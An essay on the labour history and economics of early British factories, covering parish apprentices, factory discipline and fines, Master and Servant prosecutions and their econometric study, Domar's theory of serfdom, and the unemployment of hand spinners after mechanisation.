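Owners who could not attract enough families took parish apprentices. In West Yorkshire, according to Kirklees Cousins' *From Workhouse to Mill*, owners hired locally at first and turned to urban workhouses when their mills needed more workers than the area could supply.

Parish officers bound a child by drawing up an indenture, a written contract with the new master, which two magistrates approved. The child had no say, and parents who objected could lose their relief. Boys originally served until they were 24, and girls until they were 21 or married. Parliament lowered the boys' age to 21 in 1778, but a child bound at eight could still serve for thirteen years. The mill owner provided food, clothing and a bed, and usually paid no wages. The parish often gave him a few pounds and a set of clothes for taking the child. The parish immediately stopped paying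 for the child's keep, and because the child gained a settlement at the mill after forty days, the home parish would probably never have to support them again.

Nobody has a reliable national total for parish apprentices in mills. In 1815 a House of Commons committee reported that London parishes had bound 5,815 children between 1802 and 1811, and had sent 2,026 of them, just over a third, to manufacturers in the country. The rest went to trades, ships and households nearer home. A frequently repeated estimate is that cotton mills had 20,000 apprentices in 1800. If London sent about 200 children a year and each served ten years, London would account for only about 2,000 apprentices at any one time. So the estimate can be right only if other towns sent many more children, or if London had sent far more in the 1790s.

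Katrina Honeyman, who made the first detailed study of parish apprentices, thinks they were vital to the early mills. She doubts that parishes were always quick to get rid of them, or that every early factory master was harsh. Withall (2014), in *Shipped out?*, a thesis on port towns, notes that recent historians have paid more attention to children in farming, domestic service and the older trades. One of these historians, Jane Humphries, drew on more than 600 working men's autobiographies for her book about child labour. In them, boys commonly started work because their fathers had died or earned too little. Parish apprentices were a minority of working children, but they mattered a great deal to mill owners in places where few families lived.

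### Blincoe, Quarry Bank and the decline of the system

In 1799 the parish of St Pancras in London sent Robert Blincoe, aged about seven, to Lowdham Mill near Nottingham with around 80 other children. According to the memoir that the journalist John Brown wrote from Blincoe's recollections, workhouse officers had promised the children roast beef, plum pudding and rides on their masters' horses. Blincoe later moved to Litton Mill in Derbyshire, where he remembered hunger and savage beatings. Campaigners for shorter factory hours published the memoir, so they had an interest in making the mills look cruel. Pollard considers Blincoe's sadistic master untypical, but notes that one of Blincoe's overlookers earned a bonus if output rose above a set amount and would lose his job if it fell below. These terms gave the overlooker a reason to hit slow children even if the owner disapproved.

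Conditions seem to have been better at Quarry Bank, the mill Samuel Greg opened at Styal in 1784. In 1790 he built a separate house for about 90 apprentices, who made up roughly half of his workers around 1800. In 1806 two apprentices, Joseph Sefton and Thomas Priestley, ran away to London to see their mothers. Sefton told a magistrate that he had no complaint against Greg, though he had good reason to say so if he expected to return to the mill.

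Public concern had begun before Blincoe was born. In 1784, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, the Lancashire magistrates sent Dr Percival and other doctors to investigate the cotton mills. Sir Robert Peel, a manufacturer and MP with nearly a thousand apprentices, found that he could not properly regulate even his own factory. In 1802 he persuaded Parliament to pass the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act, which limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, phased out night work, and required owners to provide some schooling and separate bedrooms for boys and girls. Enforcement depended on unpaid local visitors, so many owners could ignore the Act.

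An act of 1816 had more effect on recruitment because it barred London parishes from binding children to masters more than forty miles away, which ruled out almost every northern mill. It also set a minimum age of nine for parish apprentices. In 1819 Parliament applied the same minimum to all children in cotton mills and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours of work a day.

The practice was already declining by then, mainly because steam engines let owners build in towns, where thousands of families had children to send to work. Owners did not have to house or feed these children and could dismiss them when trade was bad, whereas they had to keep apprentices through a slump. They also could not threaten apprentices with dismissal, and Pollard says that many employers gave up apprenticeship to gain that power. The Gregs, whose mill stayed in the country, took apprentices until 1847.

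Low cost was probably not the only reason mill owners asked for apprentices. Owners paid them no wages but paid for a house, food, clothes and a superintendent, which they would hardly have done unless they needed workers. When they could get other children, most owners preferred to hire them for wages.

### Fixed hours, fines and the clock

Weavers, cutlers, potters and many other pieceworkers kept "Saint Monday", an unofficial holiday that often ran into Tuesday, and then worked very long hours to finish by Saturday. E. P. Thompson, in *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism* (1967), found this rhythm wherever people controlled their own work. Hired farm servants had much less freedom. One seventeenth-century writer expected a ploughman who lived with his employer to rise before four in the morning and finish at eight at night. Mill hours were therefore probably a greater shock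 to weavers than to farm servants.

Henry Houldsworth, a cotton spinner in Glasgow, found the hand spinners so irregular in their work that once he had machines he wanted "a new set of hands as soon as possible". Pollard remarks that skilled men were often worth less to a factory because of the habits they brought. Those habits would have counted against the people whose trades the machines were destroying.

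Many workers resisted by staying away. Around 1800, mill spinners were still missing on Mondays and Tuesdays. McConnel and Kennedy replaced any spinner who had not arrived within two or three hours of starting time on a Monday, assuming he had left for good. One hosier gathered his men into a workshop, but they resented losing the right to come and go and to choose their own holidays. Other workmen jeered at them after hours, and he had to close the workshop.

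Employers disciplined workers with rules and fines. The fine for an ordinary offence was usually between 6d. and 2s., or from two hours' to a day's pay. At Fernley's mill in Stockport, swearing, singing or being drunk cost 5s. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2003), in *Factory Discipline*, quotes a list of fines from another cotton mill between 1805 and 1813, which includes "Riding on each other's back" and "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". The Strutts held back a sixth of wages for three months and then paid it out, minus deductions for misconduct. A family earning 24s. a week would have had 52s. withheld by the end of the quarter. Some cotton mills also bound workers by contract for between five and twenty-one years, and employers could prosecute anyone who left early.

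In 1833 a royal commission asked factory owners how they made children obey. About 600 firms replied. Pollard counts 353 that mentioned dismissal, 101 that mentioned fines or deductions and 55 that admitted to beating, a figure he thinks is far too low. Only 34 answers mentioned kindness, promotion or a reward. Pollard points out that dismissal works only when an employer can find a replacement. The replies therefore suggest that most owners in 1833 could find another child fairly easily. The shortages that Greg and the Ashworths reported a year later may have been confined to certain places and ages.

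Workers and owners also fought over working time. Thompson quotes a witness from Braid's mill, where only the master and his son had watches. One other man had owned a watch, but he had to hand it over after telling the others the time. At Dundee, managers put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night. Another witness described a clock whose minute hand dropped three minutes at once, which cut a half-hour break to 27 minutes. Over 300 working days, each worker would have lost fifteen hours. Thompson thought factory workers gradually accepted their employers' view of time and learned to bargain over it. The first generation learned from their masters that time mattered, the second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third struck for overtime pay.

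### Marglin and Clark on why factories existed

Although people strongly disliked factories, owners did not leave them to work at home. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1974 that this was because owners wanted control. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, explains Marglin's claim that factories did not at first produce more from the same labour and materials. If ten hours at home and ten hours in a factory yield the same amount of cloth, the owner gains from the factory only by getting longer hours, harder work or a larger share of the proceeds. The historian David Landes replied that factories succeeded because division of labour and machines made goods more cheaply.

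Clark compared workers who used the same techniques inside and outside factories in the early nineteenth century. Factory workers earned about 17% more per piece and about 60% more per week, so they must have produced about 37% more per week (1.60 / 1.17 = 1.37). At the piece rate paid outside factories, that extra output would have raised their weekly pay by 37%, so more than half of the 60% was payment for producing more. Clark estimates that workers in the hand trades usually did the equivalent of 45 to 53 hours of factory work a week, while factory owners required 60 to 70.

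Manufacturers usually said that they needed fixed hours because everyone's work depended on everyone else's. Ashworth, a cotton manufacturer quoted by Marx, claimed that one worker who left the mill made £100,000 of capital useless. Clark tests this with an imaginary weaving mill that stays open for 79 hours a week and lets people come and go, provided that each does 66 hours' work. The extra fuel, supervision and stocks of half-finished goods would have added only about 3% to the wage bill, which is too little to explain why owners would pay 17% more for each piece to have fixed hours.

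The potteries support Clark's view. A simple piece of earthenware passed through at least twenty groups of workers, so irregular hours should have caused more trouble there than in a weaving mill. Yet potters kept their freedom over their hours into the twentieth century. They used little expensive machinery, so an owner gained little by making each of them work more. In a mill, where each worker used costly machines, an extra third of output from the same machines could pay for higher wages.

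Marglin and Clark therefore agree that discipline was profitable because it got more work out of people, but disagree about whether workers wanted it. In an earlier article, also called *Factory Discipline*, Clark (1994) concluded that "workers effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder". He compares them to dieters. Starting five minutes late makes no visible difference to Saturday's pay, so a weaver at home does it repeatedly and earns less that week than he wanted. A factory with locked gates solves this problem. In the parish of Manchester, 182 cotton mills were competing for workers in 1838, so no owner there could easily have imposed bad conditions without paying higher wages to compensate.

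Two facts count against Marglin's argument. Some owners tried to gather hand weavers and knitters into factories before they had powered machines, and these factories failed. If control over workers had been enough to make a factory profitable, more of them should have survived. Owners also had to give workers part of the gain through the higher piece rate.

Clark's evidence is much weaker on what workers wanted. As he admits, a weaver who wanted to earn more could have agreed to a weekly quota, or rented a place at a machine, as Sheffield cutlery grinders did for decades, without giving up control of his day. Managers who secretly put back the clock were making people work longer than they had agreed to. The campaign for a ten-hour day also suggests that many workers thought the hours too long, though they might still have wanted strict rules within a shorter day. Higher factory pay doesn't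 prove that people welcomed the bargain either, because some hand trades were in decline and home work was becoming a worse alternative.

Clark's argument about self-control hardly applies to children. A girl of ten did not choose the mill to make herself more punctual, and a parish apprentice had no choice at all. Clark's account may fit an adult weaver in Manchester in 1838, who could walk to a hundred other mills, but Marglin's fits Lowdham in 1799 much better.

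Berg criticises Marglin and Landes for paying too little attention to the supply of labour. In the West Riding, where access to land kept workers scarce, independent clothmakers survived well into the nineteenth century. In the East Midlands there were too many framework knitters, so merchants could exploit them in their own homes. An employer's control over workers depended on how many other people would do the work, whether or not he owned a factory.

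### Children, young women and displaced men

The early mills relied on young workers to an extent that is easy to underestimate.

| Workforce | Date | Age or sex of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 143 water-powered cotton mills in England and Scotland | 1788 | Two thirds were children |
| Horrocks, Miller and Co., cotton | 1816 | 73% under 18, including 13% under 10 |
| Cotton mills in parliamentary returns | 1816 | 17.7% were adult men |
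| Marshall's Water Lane flax mill, Leeds | 1831 | 83.8% under 21 |
| 19 large woollen mills in the West Riding | 1833 | 50.5% under 18 |
| Cotton mills in England and Scotland | 1835 | 43% under 18 |

The figures for 1788 and 1835 come from Saylor Academy's *The First Factories*, and the rest from Pollard. If the 1788 count left out older teenagers, the fall to 43% was steeper than it looks.

Children worked for low wages and also made adults more productive. Berg cites a description from the 1760s of a Birmingham button maker who earned 14d. to 18d. a day. With a child on 1d. or 2d. a day to place and remove the buttons, he stamped at least twice as many as he could alone, and the labour cost of each button fell by about 45%. In the cotton mills, children's small hands made them good at joining broken threads. When spinners or parents brought their own children as assistants, the owner did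 not have to find or supervise them.

Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, gives another reason, which matters more for displaced villagers. Adults with no factory experience were not very productive in a mill, so the first owners hired children and trained them. As the industry grew, some of those children became experienced adult workers, and children's share of the workforce fell well before Parliament passed an effective child labour law in the early 1830s. Most adult factory workers had started as children, and mills in the larger cotton towns, where experienced adults were easier to find, employed fewer children for each man.

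Many of those who stayed on were young women, who tended the machines that prepared cotton for spinning and later the power looms. The 1841 census counted about 62,000 girls and young women under twenty in cotton manufacture, compared with about 45,000 boys and young men. Owners wanted some grown men as mule spinners (who ran the largest spinning machines), mechanics and overseers. But a man of thirty-five who had lost a cow pasture or a small farm could rarely do these jobs, and owners had plenty of younger people to train for them.

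Such a man could still benefit from the mills if he had daughters of the right age, or if the growing towns needed builders, carters or miners. In the depression of the 1820s, lead-mining families began leaving Swaledale in Yorkshire for the textile and coal districts, and many more followed after 1850. Batman and Southern (2025), in *Chain Migration from the Lead Mines of Yorkshire to the Coal Mines*, traced 42 members of one such family, the Aldersons, who moved to Burnley between 1851 and 1911. Most of the men became coal miners, and their wives and daughters worked in the cotton mills.

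## What prosecutions for leaving a job reveal about employer demand

Some mill owners prosecuted workers for leaving before their contracts ended. They presumably wanted to keep those workers, because an employer who could hire equally good replacements at the same wage could let a leaver go. Court records might therefore be better evidence of the demand for labour than letters such as Robert Hyde Greg's, since it took a mill owner almost no effort to complain that he was short of hands. But employers could also go to court to break a strike, to frighten other workers or to avoid paying the going wage. Prosecutions are convincing evidence of demand only if most were for leaving, and if employers brought more of them when they had more use for workers.

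### Leaving work as a crime

In 1351, after the Black Death had killed much of the workforce, Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which compelled people to work for set wages. Eighteenth-century parliaments added penalties for leaving particular trades: tailoring in 1720, shoemaking in 1722, woolcombing and weaving in 1725, and mining, pottery, glassmaking and many others in 1747. The Master and Servant Act of 1823 covered nearly all manual workers, from farm labourers to mill hands. It allowed a magistrate to sentence a worker who broke an employment contract to up to three months' hard labour, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil claim.

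The main economic study of the law is *Coercive contract enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013). In a typical case, the employer complained to a magistrate, a constable arrested the worker, and the magistrate threatened prison unless the worker went back, which most agreed to do. Only contracts for more than a year had to be in writing, so magistrates could convict a worker for breaking a spoken promise to work for a month or a year. In seven sets of figures for the years after 1800, employers won at least 70% of cases, and in three of those sets they won every case. In 1844 a potters' newspaper complained that manufacturers filled nearly every seat on the magistrates' bench.

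A reform of 1867 made a fine the normal penalty, but magistrates could still order people back to work and imprison those who refused or could not pay. The Employers and Workmen Act of 1875 made a worker's breach of contract a civil matter.

Some employers took the same worker to court repeatedly. The *Web Appendix* to Naidu and Yuchtman's article describes the case of a man named Cutler, who agreed in 1871 to forge fire-irons for a firm for five years. The firm summoned him in April 1873 for staying away, and he paid £11 8s. in compensation. He still did not return, so in July the magistrates ordered him to complete the contract and give security that he would. He refused and spent three months in prison. In November the magistrates ordered him to pay another £11 14s., and a higher court upheld that order because neither the first payment nor the prison term had ended the contract. By then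 the firm can hardly have expected much willing work from Cutler. It may have wanted the money, or to warn its other forgers.

The existence of such a law does not show that employers were short of workers at any particular time. Steinfeld (2002), in *Freedom of Contract and Freedom of Person*, argues that lawmakers in many countries believed a labour market could not work unless courts held workers strictly to their promises. How often employers used the law each year is better evidence of a shortage.

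### When it paid to prosecute

Suppose, with invented figures, that a collier has agreed to work for 12s. a week and has 26 weeks left to serve. He leaves because another pit offers him 15s., and his old employer would also have to pay 15s. for a replacement. Getting him back saves the employer 3s. a week, or 78s. over the rest of the contract. Court fees were at most 40s., so prosecuting him saves money. If the going wage is only 13s., getting him back saves just 26s., and the employer is better off letting him go.

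The employer might lose the case, and the collier can also weigh that chance. Suppose that three prosecutions in four succeed, and that a conviction would cost the collier the equivalent of 60s. in lost wages and hardship. At a going wage of 15s., leaving would give him one chance in four of gaining 78s. and three chances in four of losing 60s., so he stays. At 20s., he would gain 208s. if the prosecution failed, which is just enough to make leaving worthwhile.

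| Going wage | What the collier does | What the employer does | Court case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12s. | Stays | Nothing | No |
| 13s. | Leaves | Lets him go, because a case would cost more than it is likely to save | No |
| 15s. | Stays, because he expects a prosecution | Nothing | No |
| 20s. | Leaves and takes the risk | Prosecutes | Yes |

This simplifies Naidu and Yuchtman's model, in which prosecutions happen only when other employers would pay well above the contract wage. A rise in prosecutions is therefore a sign of rising demand. But court records leave out the collier who turns down 15s. out of fear, and such men may have far outnumbered those who took the risk.

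A prosecution also implies a minimum value for the worker. With 26 weeks left on the contract and a 40s. fee, even an employer who is certain to win gains nothing unless the collier is worth about 1s. 6d. a week more than his wage. This holds only if the employer wants that man back, which he may not if he is prosecuting him to keep fifty others at work.

### Prosecutions in good years and bad

Naidu and Yuchtman used official counts of prosecutions in 219 districts of England and Wales from 1858 to 1875. Employers brought more than 10,000 cases a year under Master and Servant law, or roughly one for every 2,000 inhabitants. In 1875 there were 14,353, compared with 11,986 prosecutions for thefts of less than five shillings. That is a lot for a single offence, but only a small fraction of workers were prosecuted each year.

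Most cases seem to have been about workers leaving their jobs. The two economists classified several hundred cases from 60 districts, using descriptions from an 1874 parliamentary inquiry. In the median district, about 70% were against workers who had left early, and most districts had no cases about strikes. Only about a tenth of all prosecutions between 1858 and 1875 ended in prison or a whipping, and about a fifth ended in a fine. Most of the rest ended with an order or agreement to return to work, but some ended with a small compensation payment or with the employer releasing the worker. These outcomes are consistent with employers wanting their workers back, since imprisoned workers could not work for them.

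The legal historian Robert Steinfeld had already noticed that prosecutions rose when unemployment fell. In 1866, a witness from the potteries likewise told a parliamentary committee that good trade had caused the increase in cases. He said that better offers were available because "the paucity of hands has increased the value of labor", but that potters on yearly contracts could not leave to take them.

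An economic boom could also increase prosecutions for other reasons, such as the growth of trade unions. Naidu and Yuchtman therefore looked at three industries whose prices moved differently: cotton textiles, pig iron and coal. A higher coal price makes each collier's work worth more to the mine owner, but has little direct effect on employers in a district without mines. They tested whether prosecutions rose more in coal districts than elsewhere when the price of coal rose, and did the same for iron and cotton. For cotton, they used the price of cloth relative to raw cotton. They allowed for lasting differences between districts and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

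Prosecutions rose with all three prices. In their 2011 working paper, Naidu and Yuchtman estimate that a 25% price rise led to 16 more prosecutions a year in each district of an iron-producing county, almost 7 in a coal county and about 10 in the county with the most textile workers. These are large increases compared with the average of 48 prosecutions a year per district.

Naidu and Yuchtman also checked whether magistrates and police had simply become stricter in good years. If so, prosecutions for begging and vagrancy should have risen too, but they hardly changed. They admit that this test is imperfect, because there are probably fewer beggars when work is plentiful. Leaving out 1872 to 1875, when coal and iron prices soared and unions grew fast, barely changed the results. Prosecutions for leaving a job responded more strongly to prices in rural districts than in towns, perhaps because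 rural employers had more trouble replacing workers.

In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced every regression table in the original paper, then varied the method and found the results less secure. The findings held in half of their checks. On average, the test statistics, which measure how clearly an estimate differs from zero, were 74% as large as in the original.

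Two of their changes mattered most. The first compared Master and Servant cases directly with other kinds of prosecution. This gave a weaker result, which could mean that other prosecutions also rose in good years, or only that they varied too much for a precise comparison. The second compared each district only with districts in the same region and year. This removes the effect of any regional event that coincided with a price rise, but it also removes some of the effect the study was meant to measure, because a coal boom in Durham would raise the demand for workers across much of the north-east.

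This record is about average for the journal that published the study, but that average is not especially reassuring. *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a review of 17 of the journal's articles. On average, 51% of checks gave statistically significant results, and the test statistics were 70% as large as the originals. It still seems likely that employers prosecuted more when labour was scarce, because the unemployment figures and the witness from the potteries agree with the price evidence. The estimates of 7, 10 and 16 extra cases are much less certain.

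### Wages after 1875

Repeal in 1875 is another test of the inference. If employers had used the courts to keep workers they would otherwise have had to pay more, wages should have risen after repeal, especially where prosecutions had been common.

Naidu and Yuchtman compared county wages from 1851 to 1905 and found that wages rose by an extra 1 to 1.5% after repeal where prosecutions per head had been about 70% higher. Wages also began to follow prices more closely. In coal counties, a 10% rise in the price of coal went with wages about 1% higher after 1875, whereas before repeal there was no clear connection. Once they allowed for this closer link, they found no separate rise in wages where prosecutions had been common. Workers apparently gained from repeal mainly because they could now take advantage of good years.

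The effect of repeal on wages is hard to separate from that of growing unions. Parliament had fully legalised unions in 1871 and passed a new law on strikes alongside the 1875 Act. The Durham Miners' Association grew from 1,899 members in 1870 to 38,000 in 1875. Naidu and Yuchtman control for union strength using membership of the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, which is a poor guide to how well miners were organised. The timing is also somewhat uncertain. Wages in the high-prosecution counties were higher in 1876–80 than before repeal, but the difference became statistically clear only in the 1880s.

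### Domar on scarce labour and serfdom

Economists have asked more generally when employers turn to force. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, began with Russia, where most peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. During that time Russia conquered the Volga lands, and peasants left the centre of the country for better soil. The government had given its soldiers estates so they could live off the peasants' work, but these landowners now had to compete for labour. Under pressure from them, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

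Domar's explanation starts from the point, which Dobb also made about the American colonies, that people who can get their own land are hard to hire. If a landowner pays a peasant as much as the peasant could produce on free land, nothing is left as rent. Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously". The state can support a class of idle landowners where land is plentiful only if it stops the peasants from leaving.

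Domar also described the reverse case, in which population grows, land runs short and wages fall towards the minimum on which people can live. A free worker then costs hardly more than a serf and may work better, so owning people becomes pointless and they "become free provided they stay poor".

This limits what we can infer about demand from compulsion. If employers use force when workers are scarce, those who don't use it may simply have plenty of poor people to hire. Mill owners who gave up parish apprentices still wanted children, but by then they could hire them in the towns.

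Domar knew that scarce labour alone did not produce serfdom. The Black Death left England with far more land per person, yet serfdom did not return. He suggested that landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. England's rulers did respond with compulsion, through the Statute of Labourers, but peasants kept enough freedom of movement to benefit from the shortage.

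### Scarcity and the chance of escape

Other historians, including M. M. Postan, held that labour scarcity weakened serfdom after the Black Death. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, they reasoned that peasants could move to holdings that the dead had left vacant, so lords had to offer them better terms. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) presents a model in which Domar and his critics could both be right.

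In the model, an employer decides how much to spend on threatening workers, for example through guards, confiscated papers or friendly courts. A worker who refuses the job gets their outside option minus the harm the employer can inflict. If the outside option is worth 10s. and the threat takes away 4s., the worker will accept a job worth 6s., so the employer uses threats to pay less.

The worker also has to make an effort, which the employer encourages by paying for success. A threat lets the employer pay less for each success, so it saves more money when the worker succeeds often. When output sells for more, the employer wants more effort and so gains more from threats. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect. If the worker has a better outside option, effort becomes more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it, pays for success less often and gains less from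 threats.

Scarce labour raises both the price of output and the worker's outside option. In the model, employers use more compulsion if scarcity raises the value of what the worker produces by more than it raises the outside option. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a worker produces goods worth 20s. a week and could get 10s. elsewhere, a gap of 10s. If a plague raises these figures to 26s. and 12s., the gap widens to 14s. and employers use more compulsion. If it raises them to 22s. and 16s., the gap narrows to 6s. and they use less.

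This could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but later spread in the east. Eastern towns were few and weak, so runaways had fewer places to go, and western buyers were paying well for eastern grain. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the idea using 1757 data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia. They found that landlords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar had predicted, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful.

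Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model fits Victorian Britain only partly. It assumes that employers do not compete for workers, which is reasonable for serfs but not for colliers within walking distance of several pits. It also covers people whom an employer forces into a job, whereas most workers under Master and Servant law had agreed to their contracts and later wanted to leave. Parish apprentices fit the model more closely.

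In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, better offers elsewhere lead to less compulsion, but in Naidu and Yuchtman's they lead to more prosecutions, because the wage is already fixed and a worker with a better offer has a reason to break the contract. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an early draft of Naidu and Yuchtman's study as evidence for their labour demand effect. The prosecutions fit that effect, but a rise in the price of coal also raised wages at the next pit, so we cannot tell from the prosecutions whether labour demand or better offers mattered more.

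### Which workers, and when

These figures don't cover the first factories, because district figures for prosecutions start in 1858, almost ninety years after Arkwright began building at Cromford. By then, mill owners also employed many more experienced adults who might leave. Horrockses and other leading cotton mills in Preston regularly prosecuted people for quitting without notice or staying away, but nobody can say whether prosecutions in the 1790s rose and fell with the price of yarn.

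The shortages behind the prosecutions were often shortages of skilled workers. *Contracting Coercion* (2003), a review of Steinfeld's book on the subject, describes how he uses court records, parliamentary debates and prosecution figures to argue that many British workers were not "free" by modern definitions. In his reply, also called *Contracting Coercion*, Steinfeld argues that many employers chose binding contracts because booms regularly left them short of skilled manufacturing workers. He rejects the view that nineteenth-century employers always had a surplus of workers, since they could then have hired and dismissed people as they pleased and would have had no reason to hire anyone for a fixed term.

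This is a good argument against the view that the labour market was permanently overcrowded, but we can infer little from it about people with the wrong skills. A firm that pursued Cutler through the courts for more than half a year would not necessarily have hired a handloom weaver to replace him.

### Steady pay and cheap labour

Some workers wanted long contracts, even though they could go to prison for breaking them. In 1844 coal owners replaced a yearly contract with a monthly one, and the miners asked for six months. In 1854 miners in Durham asked to return to yearly contracts. A witness said the men at one ironworks disliked the idea that their employer could dismiss them at any time.

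Naidu and Yuchtman think these contracts worked as a kind of insurance. Suppose a man could earn 16s. a week in good years and 9s. in bad ones, an average of 12s. 6d. if the two are equally common. He might prefer a steady 12s., and the employer would save 6d. a week on average. But the employer would lose money on him in bad years and could recover it only if he stayed in good ones, so no employer would make the offer without some way to stop him leaving. On this view, workers accepted the threat of prosecution in return for steadier pay.

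The bargain depended on employers keeping their side of it in a slump. As evidence that they did, Naidu and Yuchtman cite a tradition in textiles, iron and coal of looking after workers when trade was bad, and how few cases were brought against employers, about 3% of those in the 1874 report. Workers may also have brought few cases because they had little hope of winning, and three-year contracts had not protected the southern migrants in the slump of 1837. Unions also campaigned hard to repeal the law. Naidu and Yuchtman explain this partly by its use against strikes and partly by the savings, friendly societies and union funds that had given workers other ways to get through bad times.

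Employers can also use compulsion mainly to keep wages down. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, study 14 sugar colonies in the British West Indies after the end of slavery in 1838. Freed people could often live by farming small plots without legal title. Planters lobbied colonial governments to evict and jail these squatters, which made it harder to refuse plantation work and let planters pay less. The planters wanted workers, but we cannot infer from their use of force how many they would have hired at the wage that freed people wanted.

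A collier who left a job at 12s. a week for one at 15s. would dig coal for either owner, so prosecuting him did not add to the number of colliers at work. It determined only which owner employed him and whether he earned 12s. or 15s. After 1875 his old employer could no longer have him arrested for leaving. If that employer raised his pay to 15s. to keep him, the raise was better evidence of how much he needed the collier than a prosecution would have been.

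## The jobs that machines destroyed and the course of wages

In the decades when mill owners were advertising for families and taking apprentices from London workhouses, their machines put several hundred thousand women out of work. This happened because the owners needed far fewer workers than hand spinning had employed, and mostly wanted them in other places and on other terms.

### Hand spinning before and after the machines

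In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, the Cambridge historian Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun yarn by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, helped by some children. The economic historian Joyce Burnette notes that supplying one weaver could take as many as ten spinners.

Most spinners worked at the wheel when they had no other work, especially in winter, and left it for the harvest. A count of 700,000 spinners therefore includes many part-time workers. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, suggest that spinning all of Britain's wool, flax and cotton in 1750 might have required more than 500,000 full-time workers. On either figure, hand spinning was the largest manufacturing occupation in the country.

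Machines replaced hand spinning first in cotton, and later in wool and flax. Between 1760 and 1830 they raised output per worker more than a hundredfold. Workers attacked some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed a tax on spinning machines because they replaced labour. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the government did nothing.

Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider compares what observers wrote about women's work at three dates. Around 1770 Arthur Young found work for women widely available on his tours of England, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In the early 1830s the royal commission on the poor laws sent parishes a questionnaire, and 1,563 of the replies describe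 a much greater shortage of work. Of these parishes, 14% reported no work for women, 34% reported little or irregular work, and 19%, some of which are also counted in the 34%, reported that women's work was seasonal.

The parishes that replied in the 1830s were not the same set of places Young had visited, so Schneider also looked at the places that appear in both sources. Around 1770 all of these places had some work for women, and it was described as little or irregular in only one. More than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none mentioned spinning, half had only little or irregular work, and more than a fifth had seasonal work.

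These replies show how widespread the problem was, but not how many women it affected. Most came from clergymen, magistrates and parish officers, who may have been glad to blame their high relief bills on distant machines. Women were also losing farm work in the arable counties in the same years, so spinning machines cannot explain the lack of work in every parish. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, and the difference between the two dates in the same places is hard to explain unless that loss mattered a great deal.

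Eden's findings suggest that the worst effects came after 1797, when the machines had spread beyond cotton. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects on women to the 1780s and finds that they lasted until at least the mid-1830s, so a woman who lost her spinning work at 25 could have been underemployed for the rest of her life.

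### Why the spinners did not move into the mills

The mills offered too few jobs to replace hand spinning. Schneider finds that in the 1851 census, factory jobs directly created by the new machines employed less than 1% of the British population, and men and boys held more than half of them. Britain had about 21 million people by then, so women and girls held at most around 100,000 of these jobs. That is about one for every seven people who had spun by hand in 1770, when the population was less than half as large.

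The mill jobs were also far from many of the hand spinners. Humphries and Schneider describe hand spinning as spread across the country, in towns, lowland villages and remote uplands, and especially common in East Anglia and the West Country. The mills were concentrated in a few districts, mostly in the north, so a farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could work in one only if her whole family moved.

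Even a woman who lived near a mill might be unable to work its fixed hours if she had young children. A writer of 1794, in a text reproduced by Fordham University, complained that girls shut up in mills from morning till night learned no household skills. He wrote that a girl spinning at her mother's wheel also nursed the younger children, gleaned, and looked after the house when her mother was out. He was defending the old way of life and probably made it sound healthier than it was, but he was right that spinning at home fitted around a family's other work.

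Low pay does not explain why hand spinners stayed away from the factories, since Humphries and Schneider put factory wages in the 1790s at about twice what hand spinners had usually earned over the century. If distance and family duties kept spinners away, early mill owners' trouble finding workers is poor evidence that work was plentiful. An owner in a Derbyshire valley could be short of workers while thousands of spinners in Norfolk were out of work.

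The parish replies describe a lack of work for women, which does not fit some scholars' argument that women left paid work in this period because they preferred to keep house. That argument may hold for some better-off families. Many families came to depend on a husband's wage before it was high enough to support them, and the parish often had to make up the difference. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, blames the poverty of farm labourers on the loss of their wives' spinning rather than on the high birth rate that Malthus's followers complained about. Allen quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who wrote of one Cotswold village in the 1820s that "This work is all now gone". This explanation does not depend on enclosure or a high birth rate, so it also applies to the many labouring families who had never had grazing rights to lose.

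### When cheaper goods mean more jobs

Mechanisation can increase the number of people in a trade. If it makes the product much cheaper, customers may buy so much more that the trade needs extra workers. Economists measure customers' response to price with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a machine raises output per worker tenfold and competition cuts the price to a tenth. If the elasticity of demand, *e*, is constant as the price falls, sales grow by a factor of 10 to the power *e*. Because each worker makes ten times as much, employment changes by a factor of 10 to the power (*e* − 1).

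| Price elasticity of demand | Sales after a tenfold rise in output per worker | Jobs after a tenfold rise | Jobs after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as large | 0.32 times as many | 0.1 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as large | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 32 times as large | 3.2 times as many | 10 times as many |

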